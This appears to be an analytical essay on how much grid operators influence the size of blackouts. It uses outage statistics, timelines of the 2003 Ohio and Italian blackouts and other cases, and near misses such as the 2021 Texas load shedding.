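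Nesti and colleagues propose that blackouts inherit their power law from city sizes, which requires neither operators nor a critical point. They argue that the sandpile comparison shows a resemblance but not a mechanism, and that the branching model's exponent of 0.5 is far too low. They found closely matching exponents for the number of customers affected by blackouts (1.31 ± 0.08) and the populations of US cities (1.37 ± 0.08).

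That match depends on which blackout record we use, since the older ones give exponents of 0.82 and 1.14 for customers. The difference between the day and night exponents is a bigger problem for the city model, in which loading changes how often large blackouts happen but not the exponent. City sizes are also the same by day and by night. Different weather might explain some of the gap, but it's hard to see how city sizes alone could produce two such different exponents.

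Of the 427 blackouts that Carreras and colleagues studied in 2004, 212 were weather-related, and leaving them out did not change the shape of the distribution. This is another hint that operators did not shape the tail. They can do little about lines that a storm has brought down, so if they had shaped it, we might expect the remaining blackouts to follow a steeper line. But a storm can also start a cascade that operators could stop, and the NERC reports often lack the detail to tell the two cases apart.

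### How the record misleads

Defects in the record can mimic or hide the effects of human operators. The table applies to a logarithmic plot of the share of blackouts larger than each size.

| Defect | How it appears in the plot |
|---|---|
| Small blackouts go unreported | The line is too flat on the left |
| Later rules bring in more small blackouts | The left part becomes steeper in later years |
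| Reports give wrong sizes | Points move sideways, most visibly at the far right |
| Few blackouts are very large | The last points scatter and may look like a bend |
| Prevented collapses are missing or appear at a reduced size | No distinct mark, but the line is lower or steeper |
| Deliberate load shedding counts from a lower threshold | The line is too flat between 100 and 300 MW, where many uncontrolled losses are missing |

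Missing reports affect much of the data, possibly even above the official reporting threshold. Nearly half of the 856 events in the NERC list for 1984 to 2006 were below both 300 megawatts and 50,000 customers. Utilities reported such events inconsistently, so Hines and colleagues dropped them. Biswas and Goehring found a kink in one region's data at 100,000 customers, twice the official threshold, which they took as a sign of under-reporting. Fitting that region's data from the official threshold would give too low an exponent.

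Reporting to NERC was largely voluntary until 2007, and reporting practices changed over time. The median annual number of blackouts affecting more than 50,000 customers rose from 11.5 before 1998 to 23.5 afterwards, with much of the increase among the smaller ones. Most of the data for 1998 is missing. Anyone comparing the years before and after a control room adopted new software would first have to rule out a change in reporting.

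The record contains few very large blackouts, so a single one can change an estimate substantially. Carreras and colleagues estimate that the average western blackout above 100 megawatts is about 1,500 megawatts, but that a single year's average would fall within 500 megawatts of that only 15 percent of the time. Assuming that cost grows as size to the power 1.5, they also estimated that blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the whole western grid raised the ratio to 55.

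How the records treat deliberate cuts matters most for judging operators. Under the rules behind the NERC data, emergency load shedding counted from 100 megawatts, but an uncontrolled loss had to reach 300 megawatts for more than 15 minutes. An uncontrolled loss of 200 megawatts therefore qualified only if it met another criterion, such as 50,000 customers without power for an hour, while a deliberate cut of the same size always qualified. Carreras and colleagues' method gave starting points of 245 and 260 megawatts for the two interconnections, both within the 100 to 300 megawatt range where the rules treated the two kinds of loss differently.

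A power cut that saves the rest of the grid is especially likely to be listed as a blackout, while milder measures appear less in the records. Hines and colleagues reasonably removed 102 reports of voluntary demand reductions and lowered voltage, because such measures don't generally interrupt service. But those reports are among the few entries that show people relieving a strained grid before customers lose power.

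Newer data fix only some of this. EAGLE-I, a US government platform, has collected customer outages since 2014 and covers more than 92 percent of US customers, so it doesn't depend on utilities deciding an event is large enough to report. But it samples only county totals, every 15 minutes, according to *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data based on overlapping times* (2025). *Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) notes that a zero may mean a connection failed, not that there were no outages. EAGLE-I's outage records give a place, a time and a number of customers, but not the cause or what operators did.

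## Sort past blackouts by the time operators had to act

We can tell from a blackout's timeline, but not from its size, whether operators had time to act. A cascade that ended within 20 seconds would have been just as large if no operators had been on duty. Sorting past blackouts by the time operators had to act gives a rough idea of how many had sizes that operators could have affected.

### Marking the timeline

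Sorting the blackouts requires three times for each event: the first failure, the last moment when an operator could have stopped the spread, and the start of the fast phase. *Extraordinary events*, a paper on how large blackouts unfold, describes a typical sequence in which a failure pushes the grid into an insecure or emergency state that requires quick, correct remedial action. The three times show how long that state lasted and how much of it operators could use.

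*Methodologies for a dynamic probabilistic risk assessment of the fast cascade* (Henneaux, Kirschen and Labeau, 2014) distinguishes the slow and fast phases of a blackout by the time between events, which is minutes to hours in the slow phase and milliseconds to tens of seconds in the fast phase. The slow phase exists because the N-1 rule normally keeps the grid stable after the first loss.

The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 shows how the marking works. The power engineers Papic and Vaiman (2016) give its collapse time as 27 minutes in their slides, *IEEE PES Cascading Failures Working Group (CFWG)*. Henneaux and colleagues put the final collapse at 03:28:05, so the first failure came at about 03:01. They start the fast phase at 03:25:21, when current arced from a line between Switzerland and Italy to a tree. The slow phase therefore lasted about 24 minutes and the fast phase less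 than three.

The middle mark is harder to place because it depends on judging something that didn't happen. According to a 2023 review of recent blackouts by Imai, Novosel and colleagues, operators have to check equipment ratings and status, coordinate with neighbouring control rooms and make the correction. If those steps take 10 minutes, Italy's operators had to start by about 03:15, which left them 14 minutes rather than 24 to recognise the problem.

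Even the start of the fast phase is debatable. Henneaux and colleagues include a three-minute gap between line failures in the fast phase of the August 2003 North American blackout, but that gap is too long by their own definition.

In NERC's response times, automatic devices act in the first minute and operators mostly make decisions after about 10 minutes. We can therefore call a blackout slow if at least 10 minutes passed between the first failure and the fast phase, fast if less than one minute passed, and borderline if the time was in between. We can then count the borderline cases once as slow and once as fast, and report the results as a range, because a single figure would look more certain than it is.

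The rule also has to cover cases in which operators knew about the problem before anything failed. *Mitigation and Prevention of Cascading Outages* (Vaiman, Hines and colleagues, 2013) reports that in India in 2012, heavily loaded lines between regions tripped after operators had tried and failed to relieve them. If we measure from when those lines tripped, the blackout looks fast. It makes more sense to measure from when operators recognised the overload, because they could already have cut load then.

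The European disturbance of 4 November 2006 is also hard to sort, in this case because an operator's own action set off the fast phase. At 22:10:11 the operator connected two busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation, at Landesbergen in Germany. Lines began tripping two seconds later, and by 22:10:30 the European grid had split into three. Under the sorting rule, this is a fast event. But Vaiman, Hines and colleagues trace it to a planned line outage that the grid company hadn't properly checked against the N-1 rule, so people had a chance to prevent it, but only before it began.

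### What people and devices can do in each phase

*Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena* (Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen, 2013) divides a blackout into stages by speed, because operators and automatic devices play different roles at different speeds. It assesses the risk that operators respond ineffectively in the early stages and the reliability of system integrity protection schemes during fast events. These schemes are automatic systems meant to save the whole grid, not just one line or generator.

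An operator in the slow phase has several options besides cutting load. In *Risk Assessment of Cascading Outages*, Vaiman, Bell and colleagues (2011) mention limiting the power that flows between areas, arming automatic schemes, splitting the grid into islands and, in extreme cases, adjusting or disabling particular relays. They also warn that operators often have little or no time to correct a wrong move in an emergency. An operator's actions in the slow phase can therefore worsen an outage as well as limit it.

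In the fast phase, some automatic devices reduce a power shortage, while others protect equipment by disconnecting it, which can deepen the shortage. When Italy separated from the rest of Europe, it was short of 6,646 megawatts. Generators raised their output and relays disconnected pumps and customers, which together provided about 12,400 megawatts of relief, nearly twice the shortage. But 7,532 megawatts of generation dropped out, which by these figures left Italy about 1,800 megawatts short. Frequency continued to fall until the remaining generators tripped.

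In 2006 the automatic response was enough to stabilise frequency. After the split, Western Europe was short of about 8,940 megawatts and then lost about 10,900 megawatts more of generation. Relays cut about 17,000 megawatts of customer load and 1,600 megawatts of pumping. Vaiman, Hines and colleagues credit grid operators with avoiding a blackout, but frequency fell to 49 hertz in eight seconds, so relays and governors must have stopped the initial fall. Operators could help afterwards to bring frequency back to normal, which took up to 20 minutes in the areas short of power.

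### How many blackouts were slow

Vaiman, Bell and colleagues report that over half of past blackouts in the Americas and Europe involved many components and were "slow" in progression. Vaiman and Papic, another contributor to the paper, repeated this claim in the 2016 slides. Neither source gives a count or defines "slow", and the slides add no new evidence.

The slides do include collapse times for individual blackouts, which we can use for a recount. The table below covers eight blackouts in North America from 1965 to 2011 and seven elsewhere from 1978 to 2003. It leaves out those without a stated time.

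| Collapse time | Number | Blackouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes or longer | 8 | Northeastern US 1965 and 2003, New York 1977, France 1978, Brazil 1984, US Midwest and Ontario 1998, Italy 2003, western US 2011 |
| 1 to 10 minutes | 4 | US West Coast 1982, Sweden 1983, western US August 1996, Sweden and Denmark 2003 |
| Less than 1 minute | 3 | Western US July 1996, Brazil 1999, Croatia 2003 |

This makes 53 percent of the blackouts slow, or 80 percent if we include the borderline cases. Some of the times are only minimums, such as "more than 30 seconds" for Brazil in 1999, so a few events may belong in a higher row. But collapse times include the fast phase, which the rule leaves out. "Over half" is a fair summary, but it depends on Brazil in 1984, which took exactly 10 minutes. Subtracting even a short fast phase would make that blackout borderline and reduce the slow share to 47 percent.

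Some indirect evidence suggests that operators had time to act in a high share of blackouts. Vaiman, Bell and colleagues cite a review of 26 major events, 19 of which started with the loss of a single transmission component. Operators would have had some time after that loss if the grid met the N-1 rule, which requires it to withstand the loss of any one component. But grids don't always meet the rule when trouble starts, as was the case with the western US grid in 2011.

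### Whether the mix has changed

The evidence for a shift comes from *An analysis of large-scale transmission power blackouts from 2005 to 2016*, by Velay and colleagues, which continues earlier work, including a survey by Lu and colleagues of 37 blackouts from 1965 to 2005. Velay and colleagues found that the nine newer blackouts tended more often to enter the fast phase directly. They also found that recent blackouts tended to happen at normal loading, with some important equipment out of service.

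That could explain the shift, because if a major line is already out for maintenance, one more failure may make the grid unstable with no slow phase in between. Imai and colleagues suggest another physical cause. Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect through power electronics, without the heavy spinning parts that slow a fall in frequency, so the grid's condition can change faster after a fault.

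Nine events are very few, though. If half of all blackouts had always gone straight to the fast phase, seven or more out of nine would do so by chance 9 percent of the time, and eight or more 2 percent of the time. Nearly all nine would have to be fast before we could reasonably rule out chance. If six were fast, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 30 and 93 percent.

The collapse times in Papic and Vaiman's slides don't show the shift either. Five of the ten blackouts in the table from before 2000 were slow, compared with three of the five from 2003 onwards. But four of those five happened in 2003, so the table has little data on the following decade.

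The choice of events could also produce an apparent change. Researchers can work out how long operators had to act only for blackouts with a detailed public account, and those tend to be large or politically embarrassing. In a list of nine, reclassifying two events changes the share by 22 percentage points, and cases like India in 2012 could easily be classified differently.

Blackout speed also differs by region. In the table, five of the eight North American blackouts were slow, compared with three of the seven elsewhere. A newer list with more blackouts from outside North America could therefore have a larger share of fast ones even if no country's grid had changed. For the same reason, we can't assume that a worldwide shift in blackout speed applies to NERC's North American record.

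Nobody seems to have sorted the blackouts since 2016 by how fast they unfolded. Power Magazine sorted 15 major blackouts in 2025, but by cause and geography. Its categories include "system stability event" and "operational/maintenance-induced cascade", and blackouts in the second could be slow or fast.

Imai and colleagues describe several later events that are consistent with a shift. In Britain in 2019, a lightning strike disconnected many small generators, and two large ones failed to keep supplying power. Frequency fell rapidly and set off automatic load shedding. In Puerto Rico in 2022, a circuit breaker failed to open after vegetation caused a fault, its backup failed too, and outages spread across the island.

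The Hokkaido blackout of 2018 is harder to sort. An earthquake led to the loss of three generating units and four lines. Emergency power from a neighbouring region then failed to keep the last major plant running, and all of Hokkaido lost supply. Imai and colleagues give no clock times for this sequence, so we can't tell whether operators had seconds or many minutes to act.

### Why the mix matters for the record

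The two-phase model assumed that every failure passes through a slow phase first. If some go straight to the fast phase, the record combines events that operators could have stopped with events that they couldn't. Removing operators would then increase only the first group. Suppose a fraction $q$ of recorded blackouts had a slow phase, and that blackouts of this kind would become $k$ times as frequent without operators. The total would then be multiplied by

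$$qk+(1-q).$$

In the invented example, when operators could act only in the slow phase, removing them made large failures 3.8 times as likely. Across all blackouts, large failures become 2.4 times as likely if half of blackouts are slow, and less than 1.6 times as likely if a fifth are.

A shift towards fast blackouts does not by itself show that operators matter less, because $k$ may change along with $q$. Slow cascades that operators stop mostly never become blackouts, so the slow share of the record also falls when operators get better at stopping them. There is reason to think operators did improve, since Imai and colleagues say the industry invested heavily in infrastructure, software and procedures after the blackouts of 2003.

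The table compares two invented explanations for the same shift.

| | Earlier period | Later period, if operators improve | Later period, if fast cascades increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cascades | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, stopped by operators | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Fast cascades | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Blackouts on record | 20 | 14 | 35 |
| Slow share of the record | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| Blackouts without operators | 30 | 30 | 45 |
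| Increase from removing operators | 50% | 114% | 29% |

The share of slow blackouts falls to 29 percent in both later periods. Losing operators would more than double the number of blackouts if operators have improved, but would increase it by less than a third if fast cascades have become more common. An analyst who had only the proportions of slow and fast blackouts couldn't tell which had happened, even with hundreds of events. The yearly number of fast blackouts would help, because it rises only in the second case, but an analyst can't get that number from a survey of selected blackouts.

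## Study the blackouts in which operators did not act in time

The surest way to measure what operators contribute would be to remove them from some grids at random and compare the results. Nobody will run that experiment, but a few blackouts resemble it because operators had time to stop a cascade and didn't. The best documented is the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which began in Ohio.

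### Ohio, August 2003

Four organisations could see some of the trouble. FirstEnergy operated the grid in northern Ohio, and a reliability coordinator called MISO oversaw it. American Electric Power (AEP) operated a neighbouring grid under a different coordinator, PJM. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy's grid narrowly met the N-1 rule until 15:05 that day.

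MISO had lost its main monitoring tool almost three hours earlier. The tool, a state estimator, combines measurements from across the grid into one consistent picture of flows and voltages. Without it, MISO couldn't run its contingency analysis. At 12:15 the estimator's results stopped making sense because its data showed a line as in service when it was out. An analyst turned off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes and corrected the data by about 13:00, but forgot to turn the timer back on and went to lunch. At about 14:40 someone noticed that the timer was off, but the estimator then failed again because the loss of a second line hadn't reached MISO's data. It gave good results from 15:41 and was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the fast phase began.

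FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. Control rooms depend on alarms because nobody can watch every line and voltage at once, and FirstEnergy had nothing to warn its operators that the alarms had failed. The main server crashed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Automatic pages went to the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but didn't check with the operators whether the alarms were working. The operators heard no alarms and assumed the grid was fine.

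| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and stays out | Nobody notices |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and stays out | Nobody notices, but calls about odd voltages begin |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton touches the tree again and stays out | At 15:42 an operator tells the IT staff that the screens aren't updating |
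| 15:45 | Smaller lines around Akron are failing | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects | Too late to act |

The operators could still have learned what was happening by telephone. AEP called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about the first disconnection of Star–South Canton. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarm, and AEP's staff then dismissed their own recording of the event as a "fluke". From 15:35, power plants called to report voltage spikes, and one FirstEnergy operator guessed it was "somebody else's problem". An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times, the last time to warn that the unit was close to shutting down. When PJM called at 15:56 to say Sammis–Star was overloaded, FirstEnergy couldn't confirm it and suspected that AEP had lost something major.

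AEP and PJM recognised an overload on the Star–South Canton line and began arranging to cut 350 megawatts of scheduled power trades between regions. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes, and the line disconnected about six minutes after AEP asked for them. The task force calculated that the cuts would have barely helped even if they had been made in time, because the line was mainly carrying power to local customers. Only a large cut in load around Cleveland would have relieved the overload.

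Sammis–Star was the last high-voltage route into northern Ohio from the southeast, and it disconnected when a relay responded to the overload as if it were a distant short circuit. Lines failed at a slow rate for three more minutes and then in quick succession. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down.

### How much load, and by when

The task force used a computer model to estimate how much load FirstEnergy would have had to shed. Cutting 500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have lowered the load on the Star–South Canton line from 91 to 87 percent of its emergency rating, and cutting another 500 would have lowered it to 81 percent. Shedding load then might not have saved the line, which had already touched a tree twice, but according to the model it would have kept Sammis–Star in service later. By 16:05 the necessary cut had grown to 1,500 megawatts, about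 an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon.

The deadline for acting is less clear. The task force concluded in one passage that shedding 1,500 megawatts at any time before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout, but wrote in another that by 15:46 it might already have been too late. The shift supervisor recognised the danger at about 15:45, so the control room had either about 20 minutes left to act or about one.

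Even 20 minutes might not have been enough. FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers by remote control, and its load-shedding plan, designed for energy shortages, relied on calling people out to operate switches. It also had no automatic load shedding for low voltage. So the task force's calculation shows what a cut would have done, but not whether the people on duty could have made one that large in time.

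The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts by the task force's count. If operators had deliberately cut 1,500 megawatts in time, the outage record would instead show a blackout about one fortieth of that size. The record would be censored in the statistical model's sense, because nothing in it would show what the cut had prevented.

The growth of the necessary cut also suggests that the operators' stopping rate falls as a failure grows, rather than staying constant.

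The Ohio timeline also casts doubt on the official time limit for operators. After losing Harding–Chamberlin, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under NERC's rules to make the grid secure again. Hanna–Juniper failed 26 minutes later, so operators who noticed the first failure at once but took the full 30 minutes would still have lost the second line. The line ratings also gave little warning, because Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load when it touched a tree. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall, which operators could not have corrected that afternoon.

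### Italy, September 2003

Six weeks later, operators in Switzerland and Italy had 24 minutes to respond, but they did too little, too late. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators at the time, describes the sequence. A Swiss line touched a tree at 03:01:42 and disconnected. Much of its current shifted to a second Swiss line, which then ran at about 110 percent of its capacity. The second line could carry that current for about 15 minutes before it sagged too far, but the operators didn't know about this limit.

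ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, had one operator on shift, who spent most of the first 10 minutes coordinating attempts to reconnect the lost line. These failed because the voltages at its two ends were about 42 degrees out of phase, and a safety device blocked any reconnection above 30 degrees. At 03:11 ETRANS phoned the control room of GRTN, the Italian grid operator, and asked it to reduce imports by 300 megawatts. The reduction took effect 10 minutes later. At 03:25:21 the second line hit a tree, and about 12 seconds later Italy lost its connection to the rest of the European grid.

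ETRANS's checklist for losing the first line called for a much stronger measure, which was to ask GRTN to stop its pumps and raise generation. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill into storage reservoirs, and GRTN could have had the pumps stopped within about five minutes without cutting power to any household. If ETRANS had asked for this in the 03:11 call, the pumps would have stopped at about 03:16, less than a minute before the 15-minute limit. The line lasted almost nine minutes past that limit, so there was probably more time than the limit suggests.

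The delay was as harmful as the small size of the request. UCTE calculated that even the 300-megawatt reduction could have kept the line within its limits under favourable conditions, but only if the overload had ended within 15 minutes. The reduction came after about 19 minutes.

The two control rooms disagree about what they said on the phone. ETRANS said it had told GRTN about the lost line and the overload, but GRTN said ETRANS had only asked for the reduction. Neither gave the investigators a recording. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, blamed the Italians for responding too slowly to a request it described as immediate, although nine minutes had passed before the call.

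UCTE judged that the grid met the N-1 rule before the first line failed, but it counted the pumps as an available countermeasure. The grid was therefore secure at 03:00 only if an operator in Switzerland made the right phone call and an operator in Rome acted on it. This suggests that the grid can carry more power because planners expect operators to respond to failures. Removing that response without reducing the flows would leave the grid in a worse position than one that had never relied on operators.

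Operators' mistakes explain Italy's 2003 separation from the European grid better than they explain the blackout that followed. In May 1993 most of Italy separated in a similar way, with a shortage of 4,100 megawatts, but automatic devices kept the isolated part running. In 2003 the separation was more violent, low voltage knocked out generators that Italy needed, and operators had two and a half minutes to respond before the blackout.

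### Europe in 2006 and the American Southwest in 2011

In the split of the European grid on 4 November 2006, the first lines failed only two seconds after the poorly checked switching in Germany, so nobody could have interrupted the spread. E.ON, the company responsible, blamed the failure on "errors of human assessment" and ruled out a technical fault, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006).

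More than 15 million households lost power. In its summary of UCTE's interim findings, the trade magazine Modern Power Systems credited the grid operators' immediate response with preventing a Europe-wide blackout. But UCTE represented the grid operators, and the response in the first seconds came from automatic devices.

The blackout of 8 September 2011 in southern California, Arizona and northwestern Mexico took about 11 minutes from the first line loss to the final collapse. The region's reliability coordinator reportedly issued no directives in that time. The case differs from Ohio because 11 minutes is little more than a third of the usual 30-minute limit. If a response takes 10 minutes, the operators had about a minute to recognise the danger. The grid was already in breach of the N-1 rule, so the best opportunity to act was probably earlier in the day.

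### What the operators were missing

Engineers say that operators have situational awareness if they know what is happening on the network, understand what it means and can anticipate what would happen if something else failed. The task force listed its absence at FirstEnergy as one of four groups of causes. Operators can lack it even when the information exists. FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting accurate measurements all afternoon and sending them to MISO and AEP, but they no longer drew anyone's attention to the ones that mattered.

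MISO had a milder version of the same problem. Its alarms registered the switches that opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but staff had to look up each switch to find out which line it belonged to, and they missed the alarms. FirstEnergy's operators also shared little information. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the person responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines. FirstEnergy's control room also lacked the large wall map of the grid that many control rooms have, which might have shown everyone which lines were out.

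Limited information about neighbouring grids was a problem in both Ohio and Italy. AEP's software tested too few of FirstEnergy's lines to predict the overload that followed the second failure. GRTN received live data on the most important Swiss lines, but this data was less complete than the data it had for its own grid. UCTE's experts concluded that GRTN had no duty to act on the Swiss data unprompted.

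Authority was unclear as well. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator but had no signed agreement giving it the power to issue orders. The task force thought it should have issued them anyway. ETRANS coordinated seven Swiss grid companies but was not a grid company itself, and it had no formal agreement with GRTN about stopping the pumps. A procedure from 2000 required ETRANS to fax the French and Italian control rooms in an emergency on these lines, but it sent no fax before the blackout.

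Reluctance to cut off customers, another reason often given for inaction, explains little about the two blackouts of 2003. FirstEnergy's operators didn't understand their situation well enough to face the decision, and Italy could have stopped its pumps without cutting off any customers. The task force did find such reluctance when it reviewed earlier North American blackouts. Operators would reduce power trades but were reluctant to raise generation and especially to shed load, even when the whole grid was in danger.

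### How far the cases support the claim

The Ohio case comes closest to a real experiment because the lack of response was largely accidental. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled before any of the company's lines had touched a tree, and the line failures didn't cause it to stall. In a typical blackout, operators may fail because the situation is unusually difficult, which makes it hard to separate their effect from that of the difficulty.

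FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, though in a different way, and its staff were not surprised when they failed again. No major disturbance followed the earlier failures. Operators can usually be inattentive for an afternoon without harm, because on most afternoons three lines don't fail. Anyone who studies only the afternoon that ended in a blackout will overestimate the danger of inattentive operators.

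Hindsight is a more serious problem. The task force knew which line had started the fast phase, how much load needed to be shed and where. An operator at 15:45 would have had to black out much of Cleveland or Akron without knowing any of this. If the cut had worked, no wider blackout would have occurred to justify it. FirstEnergy's operators had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for one, so it is optimistic to assume that they would have made the ideal cut even with working alarms.

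The investigators in Europe were not all neutral either. The Italian and French regulators, AEEG and CRE, refused to join an inquiry on the terms SFOE proposed, because it would have included the grid companies. UCTE's committee also included representatives of those companies. This is a reason to give more weight to the committee's clock times than to its explanations of who should have done what.

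Operators also cause failures. The German switching in 2006 is the clearest case, and MISO's analyst turned off a tool that others needed. Removing operators would eliminate their mistakes as well as their help. Suppose blackouts would become 50 percent more frequent without operators to stop them, but the 8 percent that Hines and colleagues attributed to operator error would never start. The increase would then be 38 percent, assuming that whatever replaced the operators made no mistakes.

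At the statistical model's invented stopping rate of 0.04 per minute, operators with an hour to stop a failure would be too late about one time in 11. A blackout after an hour of inaction is therefore more informative than one after 11 minutes, because only the longer delay calls for a special explanation.

| Blackout | Time before the fast phase | Chance that operators fail to stop it | Bearing on the operator's normal effect |
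|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | 60 minutes | 9% | Potentially very large, if they can see the problem and have the switches to shed load |
| Italy, 2003 | 24 minutes | 38% | Large when someone has prepared a quick remedy and asks for it |
| Southwest, 2011 | At most 11 minutes | At least 64% | Probably small once the first line has failed |
| Europe, 2006 | 2 seconds | Nearly 100% | None during the spread; the effect lies in planning and recovery |

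We can't learn from these cases how often operators succeed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that in the blackouts it studied, a trivial event, such as a line touching a tree, commonly combined with other problems, such as equipment that was out of service. But trees touch power lines every summer, and hardly any of those contacts black out a region. Spare capacity and protection must prevent many of these blackouts, and operators must prevent some. UCTE mentions that Italy had stopped its pumps in earlier emergencies when ETRANS asked. Those emergencies would be better evidence of what operators normally achieve, but presumably no one investigated them because they didn't end in a blackout.

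## Find the collapses that operators prevented by cutting load

Investigators study some of the collapses that operators prevented, mostly when cutting load left many people without power. Their reports often give the time of each order to the minute. Engineers call these events near misses, meaning failures that were heading for a much larger outage before something stopped them.

### Where to look for near misses

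Anyone who wants a list of near misses has to assemble it from several sources. The fullest are the reports FERC and NERC write after major disturbances, but there are only a few.

Energy emergency alerts are more numerous. Grid operators declare them when they are short of power or expect to be. The alerts have three levels, and at the third, operators are cutting off customers or about to. Robb (2026), who heads NERC, told Congress in *Testimony of James B. Robb* that operators declared 26 alerts in 11 days around Winter Storm Fern in early 2026. Two were at the third level, and none led to load shedding. Robb called the storm a near miss, but it was also less cold than forecast, and closed schools and businesses reduced demand. A list of alerts therefore includes some failures that were avoided because of the weather, along with those that operators stopped.

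It also leaves out some real rescues. MISO, the coordinator that lost its monitoring tool in 2003, ordered load shedding around New Orleans in 2025. MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025) classes this as a transmission emergency, which doesn't count as an energy alert. In Europe, grid operators grade incidents from 0 for an anomaly to 3 for a blackout, so most near misses should be at levels 1 and 2.

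Outage statistics are a poor place to find prevented collapses because they record the size of what failed, not of what could have failed. The US government's log of utility reports, the *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021), lists a loss of 0 megawatts and 0 customers for an event in Travis County, Texas, on 15 February 2021. A control centre there couldn't fully monitor or control its grid for more than two and a half hours during a severe statewide emergency. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had a similar problem in 2003, but lines also failed that afternoon.

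### Texas, 15 February 2021

That emergency began just after midnight, as extreme cold shut down power plants across the state. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, can import only just over 1,000 megawatts from its neighbours, so it had to balance supply and demand almost alone. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021) reconstructs the next two hours.

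ERCOT started with gentler measures, such as calling on customers who had contracted to use less power in an emergency. At 01:18 its reserves fell below 1,430 megawatts, the threshold for the highest alert level. Two minutes later it told the transmission operators to cut 1,000 megawatts of customer demand, although frequency was barely below normal. A computer program could have applied the same threshold. The later cuts required more judgement, because plants were failing faster than the first cuts could offset.

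| Time | Frequency (hertz) | Total cuts ordered (MW) | Demand still connected (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 59.944 | 1,000 | 64,256 |
| 01:26 | 60.001 | 1,000 | 63,840 |
| 01:45 | 59.820 | 2,000 | 62,690 |
| 01:50 | 59.496 | 5,000 | 61,469 |
| 01:54 | 59.304 | 5,000 | 61,590 |
| 01:55 | 59.306 | 8,500 | 61,583 |
| 01:57 | 59.689 | 8,500 | 60,454 |
| 02:02 | Just above 60 | 10,500 | 58,197 |
| 02:09 | 60.094 | 10,500 | 54,775 |

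The time limit came from relays at power plants, which were set to disconnect about 17,000 megawatts of generation if frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. FERC and NERC thought that losing this generation could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. Frequency fell below 59.4 hertz at 01:51 and stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds, which was four minutes and 37 seconds short of the limit.

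The operators had less than nine minutes to decide, because their orders took several minutes to take effect. ERCOT ordered 3,000 megawatts of cuts at 01:50, but four minutes later demand hadn't fallen. If operators had waited for the nine-minute timers to start, and their order had taken as long to take effect, they would have had less than five minutes to choose an amount and give the order.

Frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz at 01:55, the same minute in which ERCOT ordered a further 3,500 megawatts cut. That order is very unlikely to have worked so quickly, so the recovery probably came from the earlier order, with some help from automatic devices. Relays set to shed load at 59.3 hertz cut 276 megawatts near the low point, although frequency never quite fell that low. Earlier that night, the loss of a 133-megawatt generator had lowered frequency by 0.031 hertz. At that ratio, the relays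 contributed about 0.06 of the roughly 0.1 hertz that the grid needed to get back above 59.4. This crude estimate suggests that automatic devices played a real part in the best-documented rescue by operators.

By 02:30 the grid was stable enough for ERCOT to restore 1,500 megawatts. But plants kept failing, and the cuts reached 20,000 megawatts that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most in connection with the outages.

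Most of the later cuts were rationing. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for over two days, so many customers would have gone without power whoever was in control. The cuts also made the power shortage worse. Most of the gas production and processing sites that the investigators surveyed weren't on the utilities' lists of critical customers. Some lost power, which left the gas-fired plants they supplied with less fuel. FERC and NERC couldn't determine how much of the gas shortage the cuts caused.

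### How long a restart would have taken

That week, ERCOT officials said a total collapse could have left Texans without power for months. They had just ordered the cuts and were under heavy criticism, so they had a reason to stress the danger.

The restart time matters a great deal for judging the decision. If ERCOT had cut 20,000 megawatts for a full three days, customers would have lost 1.44 million megawatt-hours. A collapse at 01:54 would have disconnected about 61,600 megawatts and reached the same total in about 23 hours, so if operators could have restarted the grid sooner than that, the collapse itself would have left less energy unserved than the cuts did. However, the frozen plants would still have been frozen after the restart, so most of the rationing would still have been needed, adding to the energy lost in the collapse.

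### Other rescues since 2021

On 16 February 2021, the day after the Texas emergency began, MISO had to cut load in Louisiana and eastern Texas because its lines were carrying too much imported power. At 06:00 its staff declared an emergency because losing one high-voltage line could have started a cascade. They ordered a 500-megawatt cut at 06:05, and the line failed at 06:10. They ordered another 500-megawatt cut at 06:26, as more generators went offline.

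The feared failure happened within ten minutes of the warning, so critics can't say, as they usually can of a precautionary cut, that it might never have happened. But MISO also protected its lines by reducing the power that flowed through them to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the neighbouring grid, by about 4,300 megawatts. SPP was already short of generation and had to cut 2,718 megawatts of its own customers' load. SPP's outage figures therefore include some of the load lost to save MISO's grid.

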